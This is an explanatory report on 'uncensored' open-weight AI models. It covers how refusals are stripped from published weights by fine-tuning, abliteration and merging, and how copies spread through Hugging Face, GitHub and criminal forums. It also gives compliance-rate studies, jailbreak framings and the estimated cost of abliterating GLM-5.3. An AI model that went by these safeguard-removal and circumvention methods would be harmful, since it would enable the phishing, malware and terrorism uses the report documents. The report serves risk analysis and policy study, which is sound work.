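# Unrestricted open-weight AI models: how they are distributed and who bears the costs

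## What is an unrestricted open-weight model?

An unrestricted open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and that someone has deliberately altered to refuse far fewer harmful requests, or none. The originals mostly come from large companies such as Meta, Google and Alibaba, which train their models to refuse such requests before publishing them. Other people then take the published files, remove the refusals and post the result, often labelled "uncensored". The altered copy will normally write a phishing email, for example, which the original would normally refuse to do.

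### Weights and the two stages of training

A language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. Each weight sets the strength of a connection between the simple processing units that make up a neural network. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* compares weights to the knobs and dials on a machine. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) reports that the most common size among modified models is about eight billion weights. A model of that size takes up about 16 gigabytes, less than many video games.

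An open-weight model is one whose developer, the organisation that trained it, lets anyone download its weights, run the model and change it. People often call such models open source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, uses "open-weight" because most developers do not release the training code and data, and some attach restrictive licence conditions.

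The weights get their values in two stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands or more specialised chips. The resulting base model has a broad store of information but has not been trained to respond to people in any particular way. In post-training, which needs far less computing power, the developer turns the base model into something people can use. Workers write or rate sample answers, and further training shifts the weights towards the answers they prefer. Refusals come from this second stage, because the preferred answer to a request about making explosives, for example, is to decline politely.

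*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pre-training. Refusal training comes later, so a model that declines to explain something dangerous may well still hold the explanation in its weights. People remove refusals to get access to that knowledge.

Companies that run models on their own computers also use separate programs to screen requests and answers for harmful content. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without these filters, so the developer of an open-weight model has to rely mostly on the protections it trained into the weights.

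### Why a developer cannot take a model back

Two OpenAI releases show the difference. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, a model whose weights it had not published. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. In August 2025, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. If a similar fault had been found in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but every existing copy would have kept working as before. Casper and colleagues put its downloads at more than three million a month.

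A company that hosts its own model can fix a flaw for everyone at once, whereas a fix to an open-weight model reaches only the people who choose to install it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removing a model from the big download sites as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, though a determined person can still find a copy that someone else saved or re-uploaded.

Nor can the developer watch what happens. Requests to a company's own service pass through its computers, where staff can look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. A downloaded model can run on a machine with no internet connection at all. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, conclude that developers of open-weight models can neither monitor use nor trace a particular misuse to its source. That verdict carries some weight, since Z.AI, a Chinese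 company that publishes open-weight models itself, co-wrote the framework. (They also concede that companies with closed models have only a narrow view of what customers do with the output.)

Many people choose open-weight models for this independence. A hospital can keep patient records on its own premises, and a researcher can inspect a model without asking permission. But a developer can publish a closed model at any time and can't undo the release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse their spread.

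### Three routes to removing refusals

The AI security company 10a Labs sorts the techniques for making unrestricted models into three groups in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on a smaller set of examples that teach it to comply. Abliteration suppresses refusals by editing the weights without retraining the model. Merging blends a modified model with another, usually to gain an ability such as stronger reasoning.

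Abliteration grew out of a 2024 paper by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 popular open chat models with up to 72 billion weights and found that refusal in every one depended on a small part of the model's internal activity. When they removed that part, the model stopped refusing harmful instructions, and its other abilities barely changed. Adding more of it made the model refuse harmless requests as well. They concluded that the safety training of the time was brittle.

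Models decline requests for many reasons, including that the request is dangerous, too vague, or beyond what the model can do. A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), found that these kinds of refusal correspond to distinct patterns inside the model, with a shared core. But strengthening any one of the patterns had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. The choice of pattern mostly affected how the model refused.

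No leading family of open-weight models seems to have safeguards that withstand modification. Researchers led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight models and got past the safeguards of all 21 by modifying the models, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

### What people confuse it with

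Researchers define "uncensored" differently. 10a Labs counts only models from which someone intentionally removed the trained refusals. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts any language model that lacks proper content filtering and ethical safeguards and can therefore produce harmful content. The wider definition suits a study of what criminals can obtain. The narrower one works better for questions of cost and responsibility because it identifies an act and a person who chose to do it. It also excludes four things that resemble an unrestricted model from the outside.

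A base model has no refusals to remove because it hasn't gone through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. It may well answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. An unrestricted model keeps its instruction training and loses only the refusals, which makes it much easier to use than a base model.

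Laboratories also make "helpful-only" models, which follow instructions and rarely refuse, for internal tests of what a system could do if misused. These may behave just like an unrestricted model, but the laboratory holds the only copies, decides which staff may use them and can delete them afterwards. OpenAI did something similar when it adversarially fine-tuned gpt-oss and reported that the altered versions did not reach its thresholds for high capability.

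Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a model answers when it would normally refuse. Some people have done this by putting the request in a poem. A jailbreak doesn't change the weights, so the model will still refuse the next request that is worded plainly. A company that runs its own model can block a jailbreak once it learns of it, but it can't do this on downloaded copies of an open-weight model. An unrestricted model answers without a jailbreak, and everyone who downloads it gets the same behaviour.

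The last case is a model that had weak safeguards when its developer published it. In Sokhansanj's tests, an unmodified 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model complied with 39% of unsafe requests. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article on AI and terrorism, reports that Kimi K3, a much larger model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, tried to develop software exploits when British and American government testers asked it to, even on a service with its safety training in place. Since nobody modified such a model, the developer is the one to look at when assigning responsibility.

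The distinction is also less clear when a developer weakens safeguards by accident. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model refuse less often, as Tse and colleagues point out, so a firm that adapts a model for customer service may weaken its safeguards unintentionally and without noticing. Under the narrow definition, the resulting model is not unrestricted, however it behaves.

### A matter of degree

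The usual measure is the compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones with 50 unsafe requests, nearly all of them worded plainly. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Another AI model graded the answers for compliance, and its grades matched Sokhansanj's in 99.7% of a sample of 300 answers.

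The average for unmodified models covers only five models, and the weakly guarded DeepSeek model raises it; the other four average about 14%. Among the modified models, the most compliant answered nearly every request, while others still refused a fair number. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions, such as phishing scripts, rose from roughly zero in unmodified models to more than 75% in modified ones. It rose least for requests that invited biased or stereotyped answers, possibly because the people who remove refusals care less about those. The rates count partial answers as compliance, so 80% does not mean that four in five requests got a complete and competent reply.

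The organisation Tech Against Terrorism found higher compliance rates for modified models. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models to requests related to terrorism, and the two models with no safety training left complied with 89% and 100% of them. These rates can't be compared closely with Sokhansanj's because the requests were different, and even small changes in wording affect compliance. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that compliance across all 27 models rose from 17% to 42% when the person asking claimed to be a researcher instead of stating a harmful purpose, with the technical content of the request unchanged.

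There is no natural threshold at which a model becomes unrestricted. A label such as "uncensored" is decent evidence of what the person who modified the model was trying to do, but weaker evidence of how the model will behave.

### From hobby releases to near-frontier models

Hobbyists started the practice of removing restrictions from open-weight models. Sokhansanj dates the first jump in uploads of these modified models to mid-2023, around when Meta released Llama 2, and judges from the account names that most uploaders were individuals or small teams. On 17 June 2024, Arditi and colleagues posted a finding that gave modifiers an alternative to retraining.

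The process still required some knowledge of how language models work internally until November 2025, when free software that automated it came into use. The number of new modified models rose steeply within weeks.

Meanwhile, the original models improved, and in February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. Models of that size are too big for a home computer, but anyone who can rent enough servers can run one and offer it to others. When *Guardrails Under Test* appeared, it was not publicly known whether refusals could be removed from the newest models of this size as easily as from smaller ones. Someone had already used targeted removal on the previous generation, Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights.

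### The parties in the chain

Between the first training run and any eventual harm, a model usually passes through several hands.

| Party | Role | What it still controls once copies are circulating |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the original model and publishes its weights | Its own future releases |
| Modifier | Removes the refusals and publishes the result | Its own upload |
| Redistributor | Repackages the modified model without altering its behaviour, usually in quantized form (weights at lower numerical precision, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware) | Its own repackaged copies |
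| Host | Stores models and serves downloads, as Hugging Face does | What stays available on its platform |
| User | Runs the model, directly or inside an application | What to ask, and what to do with the answer |
| Third parties | Take no part, but may suffer the harm | Only their own defences |

One person or company can fill more than one of these roles. Some modifiers repackage their own work, and some companies run a modified model on their own servers and charge for access, so users never download it. The parties don't need to know each other. A redistributor can download a modified model from a public page without contacting the person who made it, and both may live outside the developer's country.

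Casper and colleagues warn that chains like this make it hard to determine who is accountable when something goes wrong. Suppose a fraudster uses a repackaged copy to write convincing messages to pensioners. The developer trained the model to refuse such requests, the modifier never met the fraudster, and the redistributor only compressed a file. Economists call the money a pensioner loses this way an external cost, because the pensioner took no part in making, sharing or using the model.

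## Who makes, copies and uses these models?

10a Labs published the most detailed map of this chain in September 2026. Its researchers searched Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open-weight models, for 55 terms that suggest missing safeguards, some in Chinese or Japanese. They also went through everything that 15 prolific modifiers had posted. This produced 17,727 candidate repositories (pages that hold a model's files) from January 2024 to early March 2026. The researchers then used GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, to sort them.

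GPT-5 rejected 5,367 candidates, about 30%, as search errors. Of the 12,360 it kept, 3,471 were original unrestricted models and 8,164 were repackaged copies. The other 725 were merged models and sets of harmful training examples.

No person checked GPT-5's sorting, and 10a Labs did not measure its error rate, so the individual figures are estimates. The finding that copies outnumber originals looks more reliable, because the two groups would be equal in size only if GPT-5 had mistaken more than 2,300 originals for copies.

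### Many modifiers, a few dominant redistributors

At least 1,055 accounts published originals, and 61% of them published exactly one. Together, those accounts published a little under a fifth of all originals. The 22 most prolific accounts published 31%, an average of about 50 models each.

There are nearly as many redistributors, at least 1,011, but their output is far more concentrated. Three accounts made 2,905, 936 and 364 copies, together 52% of the total, while the rest averaged about four each. Only 24% of modifiers also repackage models. 10a Labs saw no sign that the two groups coordinate, and redistributors take what modifiers have posted publicly.

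The three large accounts may be two groups, because the operator of the third claims to belong to the same team as the first. If so, that team made 40% of the copies. The accounts also seem to differ in how much they seek out models without safeguards. Unrestricted models make up 80% of the largest account's output. The second account, which has since disappeared from the site, chose models whose names or descriptions advertised a lack of restrictions. The third has converted more than 26,000 models of every kind, and only 6% of them are unrestricted, so it probably didn't choose those models for their lack of safeguards.

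Redistributors make smaller copies because many people can't run the original files. Cutting the usual 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks an eight-billion-weight model from 16 gigabytes to about 4, which an ordinary laptop can handle. The largest account runs a partly automated service and chooses at least some of the models it copies from public requests. Its request page has roughly 3,000 discussions.

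Motives are harder to establish from repository pages. The programmer who automated the removal of refusals told NPR that a handful of companies decide what is acceptable and that this creates "a stifling intellectual climate". Money is another motive. One commercial AI service commissioned an unrestricted model from a well-known modifier. Redistributors then made 73 copies of it, as they do with hobbyists' work.

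### How far the copying depends on three accounts

The 3,471 originals have 8,164 copies, or about 2.4 each. Without the 4,205 copies from the three largest accounts, 3,959 would remain, or about 1.1 per original. Because so few accounts supply so many of the copies, 10a Labs calls redistribution the narrowest point in the chain.

The second figure holds only if nobody replaced those accounts, which seems unlikely because the originals are public, the conversion is largely automatic, and about a thousand other accounts already do it. The calculation measures how much of the existing stock came from three sources, so it is not an estimate of how much would be missing a year after they stopped.

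The number of copies per original also varies widely around the average. Other people have made about 1,800 copies of one modifier's 192 originals, an average of more than nine each. Without that modifier, the overall average falls to 1.9. Some originals may have no copies, though 10a Labs does not report how many.

The search method may exaggerate the concentration among modifiers, since the researchers examined the full output of 15 accounts they already knew to be prolific and found everyone else by keyword. But *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, the 2025 study by Sokhansanj, used a different search and also found concentration. Of the 8,608 repositories it covered, from 1,303 accounts, one account hosted 18.5% and the top 20 hosted 54%.

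Copies also appear outside Hugging Face. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin and colleagues searched five other hosting platforms for the models they studied and found 33% on at least one. Some of those platforms copy models from Hugging Face to fill out their catalogues, so a model can spread without further action by its modifier or any redistributor.

### Do the models behave as labelled?

10a Labs sorted repositories by their descriptions and did not test the models. The evidence that modification works comes from the two earlier studies. The gap that Sokhansanj measured, between 19.2% compliance in unmodified models and 80.0% in modified ones, isn't a true before-and-after comparison, because the two groups don't match model for model. (10a Labs quotes 74.1% for the modified models, which comes from an earlier draft of the same paper.)

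Lin and colleagues compared modified models with their source models. They sampled 12 modified models for each production method, sent 55 harmful requests to each one and its source, and counted the answers that contained none of 227 stock refusal phrases.

| Method | Source models: answers without a refusal | Resulting models: answers without a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 21% | 78% |
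| Abliteration | 13% | 68% |
| Merging | 62% | 66% |
| Compression (nearly always quantization) | 72% | 68% |

Fine-tuning and abliteration remove refusals. Most merged and compressed models are made from models that are already unrestricted, and they keep that behaviour. The last row matters most for redistribution because it suggests that a user who downloads a small copy gets a model that refuses about as rarely as the original.

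A useless or garbled answer would also pass this test if it contained no refusal phrase, so the researchers had two other language models rate the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. For both fine-tuning and abliteration, the average rating rose from below 2 to above 4. The samples are small, but the changes are far too large to be due to chance.

### The models people start from

Western companies made the source models for 57% of the modified models that 10a Labs found, and Chinese companies for 38%. The rest came from other countries, such as the United Arab Emirates and South Korea, or had no identifiable origin.

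Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are the dominant model families. Llama accounts for 52% of the Western share, ahead of Google's Gemma at 17% and the French company Mistral AI's models at 15%. Qwen accounts for 80% of the Chinese share. These figures work out to roughly 30% of the total each for Llama and Qwen.

The share of new repositories based on Chinese models rose from 1% in the first quarter of 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43% and 51%. Sokhansanj found the same shift in a different sample, where Qwen's share of modified models rose from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards.

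10a Labs attributes the shift toward Chinese models to availability, since Qwen became one of the most widely used open-weight families and modifiers work on the models people use. The evidence doesn't favour another possible explanation, that modifiers prefer Chinese models because their safeguards are weaker. In Sokhansanj's tests, unmodified Qwen models refused more often than the unmodified Llama model did. Individual modifiers vary. One of the most productive takes 61% of its source models from Chinese families, while two others take 83% and 69% of theirs from Western ones.

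Models with three to eight billion weights, which are the easiest to run on a laptop or a home graphics card, make up 41% of the 10a Labs collection.

### What people build with them

A model by itself is of little use to someone who can't program. 10a Labs searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that run on an unrestricted model, recommend one or use one by default. General chatbots made up 37% of them. Cybersecurity tools and programs for processing documents made up 16% each, and about 6% were for erotic role-play or stories.

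10a Labs classed 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning that their developers designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the other 1,232 as "ambiguous", meaning that they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes.

An application classed as "ambiguous" is not necessarily suspicious. 10a Labs reports no class for harmless applications, so the ambiguous class would presumably include both a program that summarises a company's invoices and one that searches for weaknesses in other people's networks. The researchers point out that choosing a model without safeguards is a deliberate decision, but people can have mundane reasons for it. Models with safeguards sometimes refuse innocent requests, and a programmer may want software that doesn't stop halfway through a document about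 a crime.

A year earlier, Lin and colleagues had found a much smaller malicious share. Two security professionals spent seven days reading GitHub projects and identified 229 applications that used unrestricted models. They judged that most had benign purposes and that 14, or 6%, were built for malicious services, all of them erotic role-play or storytelling. The gap between 6% and 25% could reflect newer applications, a broader search, or the use of automated sorting instead of human readers. The malicious share depends heavily on who decides what counts as malicious, and neither figure measures how often people use the applications to do harm.

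Most of these projects also seem to have small audiences. GitHub users can bookmark a project with a star, and the 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of about seven each. More than a third of those stars went to 109 applications built on a single modifier's models. Still, 110 of the applications reach people with no technical skill through the messaging service Telegram, where anyone can chat with the model as if it were another contact.

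Programmers use only a small share of the available models. Thirty percent of the applications use one family of unrestricted models, mainly because a popular catalogue of ready-to-run models includes it. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025, and the acceleration began before automation made modified models so plentiful. This fits the 10a Labs argument that people build more when a model is easy to install, and that adding another thousand obscure models makes little difference.

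### Links to criminal services

GitHub shows only what programmers are willing to share. Lin and colleagues also looked for websites that offer an unrestricted model as a service. They started with 853 AI applications from online directories and found 188 that appeared to offer uncensored text. They identified the underlying models for 65 of these by watching network traffic, reading settings pages and following users' discussions. Fifty-two of those 65 used at least one open-weight model that the researchers counted as uncensored.

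Thirty-seven of the 52 offered erotic role-play, and ten offered help with hacking or writing malicious code. Some did more than one thing. The paper calls both categories malicious, which lumps fiction between consenting adults together with crime. In some cases the label clearly fits. One role-play service had more than 14,000 active users, and journalists had found that it offered scenarios involving the sexual abuse of children. The service had renamed its two unrestricted models, which hid their origin from customers.

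The researchers then searched three underground forums for the names of known unrestricted models and found 32 relevant listings. Twenty promoted applications, including tools sold for cybercrime. In the other twelve, experienced users explained how to build a private alternative without paying for one of those tools.

Finding only thirty-two listings on three large forums is weak evidence that criminals have little interest in these models, because the search could find only listings that named a model. It would miss a seller who renames the model, as the role-play service did, or a buyer who downloads one and never mentions it. The study shows that criminals use unrestricted models and teach each other how, but it gives no basis for estimating how many do so.

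### Why the counts disagree

Lin and colleagues identified 11,598 unrestricted models, Sokhansanj 8,608 and 10a Labs 12,360 repositories of all kinds. In May 2026, Michigan Public reported that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. Citing research by the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a group at the University of Nebraska at Omaha supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, it also reported that abliterated models outnumber those modified in other ways. In September, NCITE (2026) put the number of abliterated models at more than 5,000. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July more than 6,500 models had at least one of three labels for missing safeguards.

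| Source | Period or date | What it counts | Total | Copies within the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | Up to 1 July 2025 | Models without adequate safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 | 8,647 |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | Up to 9 September 2025 | Repositories with certain keywords | 8,608 | At least 4,609 in a format for home computers |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Repositories linked to the deliberate removal of safeguards | 12,360 | 8,164 |
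| Michigan Public | May 2026 | Abliterated models | Over 6,000 | Not stated |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three labels | Over 6,500 | Not stated |
| NCITE | September 2026 | Abliterated models | Over 5,000 | Not stated |

Copies explain much of the confusion about how many models exist. Without them, Lin and colleagues' total falls to about 2,950 and Sokhansanj's to at most 4,000, while 10a Labs counts 3,471 originals, or about 4,000 with merged models included. So three quite different methods each leave roughly 3,000 to 4,000 models that are more than a repackaged file. The agreement is partly luck, because the studies cover different periods and define their subject differently, but this range is a better guide to the number of distinct models than any of the headline totals.

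The totals again differ because the definitions differ. Lin and colleagues include a Mistral AI base model with nearly 20 million downloads, and models from 2022 that had no safeguards to remove. 10a Labs excludes such models, along with everything published before 2024.

Keyword searches wrongly include some models and miss others. Sokhansanj's list includes "roleplay", which will catch some models that people trained for fiction and left otherwise intact, and it will miss modified models with bland names. Lin and colleagues tested a simple keyword search on 2,436 models whose status they had already established, and it classified 74% of them correctly. Their own method, which traces the models and training examples each model came from, reached 99%. That accuracy applies to their broad definition, though, under which a correctly classified model may still be one that nobody modified.

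The abliteration counts are the hardest to interpret. NCITE describes its number as steadily rising, so the drop from over 6,000 in May to over 5,000 in September probably doesn't mean the models are disappearing. Neither source gives its counting method. Copies could make up a large part of both figures, since a search of Hugging Face listings would normally return them along with the originals. In mid-2025, Lin and colleagues counted compressed copies separately and found only 548 abliterated models.

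### What download counts leave out

The number of models doesn't show how many people use them, so researchers often use download counts. The repositories in Sokhansanj's study had 43.1 million downloads, slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single popular Qwen model with its safeguards in place. Repositories from five accounts received 60.6% of those downloads. Hugging Face doesn't count individual people, so these figures can't be read as numbers of users.

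According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request for certain files, including requests that only ask for information about a file. Someone who downloads a whole repository of quantized versions adds several downloads to the count, and a program that fetches the model each time it starts on a rented server adds one every time. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* confirms that the figures do not separate repeat downloads by the same user. The site can supply anonymised logs that would allow a count of distinct downloaders, but only to the model's publisher and for an extra fee.

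*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of downloads across all of Hugging Face, used the company's internal data with duplicates removed and described the public download counts as less precise. Sokhansanj had only the public counts, and had none for 837 repositories.

The download count also misses some use. A website can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers, as the role-play service with 14,000 users may have done. Hugging Face's figures also exclude copies that people get from friends or other platforms.

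These problems affect a disagreement about how much people use redistributors' quantized copies. Sokhansanj found that quantized copies made up 47.5% of repositories but received only 10.1% of downloads, and concluded that most go unused. 10a Labs treats them as the step that makes a model available to ordinary users. The 10.1% figure may be too low, because the largest account in Sokhansanj's study, which 10a Labs identifies as the largest redistributor, received 21.5% of all downloads by itself. The most likely explanation is that some quantized copies lacked a clear quantization label, since Sokhansanj counted any model without one as uncompressed. People probably use quantized copies more than the paper suggests, but nobody can say how much more from these data.

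Neither the developer nor Hugging Face sees downloaders' requests, so even a perfect count of downloaders would not show what they do with the models. The remaining evidence is anecdotal. Michigan Public describes people on X who said they had made pornography with abliterated models, and a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a New York skyscraper. In the same article, the head of an AI security company lists catching bad actors and helping with cybersecurity research as legitimate uses, and an NCITE scientist suggests that police could use modified models to simulate terrorist attacks.

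## What does it cost to make, host and run one, and who pays?

An unrestricted model is cheap to make because the modifier starts from a model that someone else paid to train. The developer pays for the training, the modifier for removing the refusals, the host for storage and downloads, and the user for the computer that runs the model. GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.AI published on 25 August 2026, is a useful example because figures are available for most of these steps. It is one of the strongest open-weight models, so its costs are near the top of the range.

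### Training the original

There seems to be no published figure for what Z.AI spent on training, but the size of the job gives a rough idea. GLM-5, an earlier model in the same family, has 744 billion weights and uses 40 billion of them at a time. Z.AI's model card for *GLM-5* puts its pre-training data at 28.5 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per token for each weight in use:

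6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations

A modern data-centre chip might sustain 400 trillion operations per second in a large training run. At that speed, the job takes about 4.75 million chip-hours, which would cost $9.5 million if each chip rents for $2 an hour.

This estimate is accurate only to within an order of magnitude. If the chips ran at half that speed, the cost would double. The estimate also leaves out salaries, failed experiments, post-training and the later work to develop GLM-5 into GLM-5.3, so Z.AI's total cost was probably several times higher.

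Part of that cost was for safety. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but withheld the weights for about two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model.

Z.AI earns nothing when someone downloads the weights. It makes money by running the model on its own computers and charging customers $1.40 per million tokens they send and $4.40 per million the model generates, according to APXML's *GLM-5.3*. Publishing the weights is partly a way to attract attention, including from investors. KrASIA reports that by late June Z.AI's shares had risen more than 2,000% since its stock market listing in January, as the previous version, GLM-5.2, drew attention for coming close to the leading American models. A good release doesn't guarantee a rise, though, and the shares fell 3.6% on the day Z.AI announced GLM-5.3.

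### Removing the refusals

The best cost figure for removing refusals from a model of this size comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the competing Claude models. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3's hacking abilities in September 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests.

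The 100% was for a version that Anthropic itself had abliterated. According to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), the abliteration took about 2,200 chip-hours, or roughly $4,400. The original model had refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, and the altered version refused between 2% and 12%. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 chip-hours, or $1,200.

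600 chip-hours is about 1/8,000 of the training estimate, and 2,200 is about 1/2,000. Comparing hours avoids guessing what either party paid for its chips. Even if the training estimate were ten times too high, removing the refusals would have taken less than half a percent as much computing as training.

Anthropic's figures cover only chip time. A few weeks of a specialist's salary could easily exceed $4,400, so a company that hired someone for the job would pay considerably more in total. Vonk points out that Anthropic also has a commercial interest here, because it keeps its own weights private and GLM-5.3 is a cheap rival. But modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release, so other people could clearly afford to make them.

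Some people who want to misuse GLM-5.3 wouldn't need to spend even that. In Anthropic's tests, two tricks that leave the weights unchanged worked 64% and 92% of the time, so abliteration could add little. Abliteration makes more sense for someone who wants to supply many users, since they pay for the modification only once.

Most people who modify models work with much smaller ones and probably spend far less. A model with eight billion weights fits on a single good graphics card, so a hobbyist who already owns such a card may pay for little more than electricity.

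### Skill, and what automation changed

The gap between $4,400 and $1,200 in effect reflects experience, since an experienced team wastes fewer chip-hours. Free software can substitute for some of that experience. 10a Labs measured what happened after a program automated abliteration in November 2025.

| | January 2024 to October 2025 | November 2025 to early March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New originals per month | About 89 | About 338 |
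| Modifiers seen by the end of the period | Roughly 640 | More than 1,055 |

The count of modifiers includes everyone who had ever published an original in the period studied, so it could only go up. The number of newcomers per month is more informative, and it rose from about 29 to about 92.

10a Labs found no models made with the program in October and 132 in November, 55.5% of that month's originals. In the first quarter of 2026, its share was 54%. One modifier used it on 72 model families in 79 days.

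Automation doesn't seem to explain the whole rise, however. If the program's 54% share held throughout the later period, it produced about 183 of the 338 monthly originals. Other methods produced about 155, still well above the earlier monthly total of 89. On these figures, the program accounts for at most 183 of the 249 extra models a month, or roughly three-quarters.

The true share could be higher or lower. There is no sign of how modifiers made about 21% of originals, and the program probably produced a few of those too. But some people who used the program would have done the work by hand if it hadn't existed. The figure of 89 is also an average over 22 months, and output may have been growing during that time. In November, modifiers made about 106 originals by other methods, which suggests that output from the older methods was only slightly above its long-run average when the program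 appeared, and that it grew afterwards.

Better source models could explain some of that growth, because each strong new release gives people another model worth modifying. Publicity around the program may also have attracted people who then chose a different method. A comparison with ordinary fine-tuned models would help separate these causes. If uploads of those had also risen by three-quarters over the same months, general growth in the hobby would be a good explanation for the increase that automation doesn't explain.

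The program seems to have kept people interested. Its users published an average of 4.6 models each, compared with 3.5 for people who abliterated by hand and 2.1 for people who fine-tuned. About 49% of its users stopped after one model, compared with 69% to 75% of fine-tuners. The difference is more striking because the program's users had only a few months to build up their totals, although early adopters may be unusually keen.

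### Storage and downloads

Hugging Face pays to store and send out the files for public models, and it normally charges neither the people who modify the models nor the people who download them. There seems to be no public figure for what storage and delivery cost per model.

Hosting one popular model can mean sending out a lot of data. Hugging Face lists 442,064 downloads of *GLM-5.3*, and a full copy at 8 bits per weight is about 750 gigabytes. Given how the site counts downloads, many of these were certainly not full copies. If one in ten was complete, Hugging Face sent out about 33 million gigabytes, which would cost around $330,000 at an assumed one cent per gigabyte.

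A typical unrestricted model is much cheaper to distribute. At the same assumed rate, a 4-gigabyte copy costs the host four cents.

Free hosting attracts developers and companies, to whom Hugging Face sells other services. Hugging Face sometimes pays for computing as well as storage. In June 2026 it pledged up to six hours of free computing worldwide for GLM-5.2, according to Machine Heart's *Hugging Face Funds 6‑Hour Free Compute for GLM‑5.2*. The offer was for the original model, but it shows that a host may consider a popular open-weight release worth subsidising. Nvidia, which Stokel-Walker names as Hugging Face's buyer, also has reason to want people to run more models, because it sells AI chips.

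### How much memory a model needs

For the user, the main expense is a computer with enough memory to hold the weights. A simple formula gives the approximate amount:

memory in bytes ≈ number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 8 billion weights at 4 bits each needs 8 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 4 billion bytes, or 4 gigabytes. At the same precision, a model with 320 billion weights needs 160 gigabytes.

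| Model | Weights | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical small model | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 320 billion | 640 GB | 160 GB |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | About 1,500 GB | About 377 GB |

The sizes of the two GLM models come from Vultr and Featherless' *GLM-5.3* (2026), two companies that rent out access to computing or models. (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 320 billion for GLM-5.3, but that is the size of the smaller Flash version.)

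Flash uses only 18 billion of its weights for each token, which makes it faster and cheaper to run. This doesn't much reduce the memory it needs, because the next token may use different weights, so the computer has to keep all of them available.

The formula covers only the weights. A model also needs working memory for the text it processes and generates, and longer texts need more of it. APXML estimates this memory at about 32 gigabytes for GLM-5.3 with a fairly short text, and lists 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips as the minimum for running the model at 16 bits.

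The same arithmetic helps explain why 41% of the repositories that 10a Labs found hold models with three to eight billion weights. At 4 bits these models need 1.5 to 4 gigabytes, so they run on an ordinary laptop. At 16 bits they need 6 to 16 gigabytes, so many modifiers can also alter them at home. The 41% includes copies, and redistributors choose what to copy partly to suit people with home computers. Developers also publish many models of this size, so modifiers have plenty to work on.

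Hardware therefore limits access most for the most capable models. A model with eight billion weights may write a convincing phishing email, but the advanced hacking abilities that worried Anthropic's researchers are found in models too big to run on a laptop.

### Renting a computer or paying a service

Tom's Hardware notes that GLM-5.2, which is nearly as large as GLM-5.3, needs a cluster of business-grade chips or a workstation with a lot of memory. Few individuals own such hardware, but they can rent it by the hour.

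At 4 bits, GLM-5.3 would just about fit on three H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each, and would fit comfortably on four. The Anthropic figures imply a price of $2 an hour per chip, or $8 an hour for four. H200s may well cost more, but even at double that price someone could use the model for an evening for less than $100. Setting up the server takes some technical knowledge.

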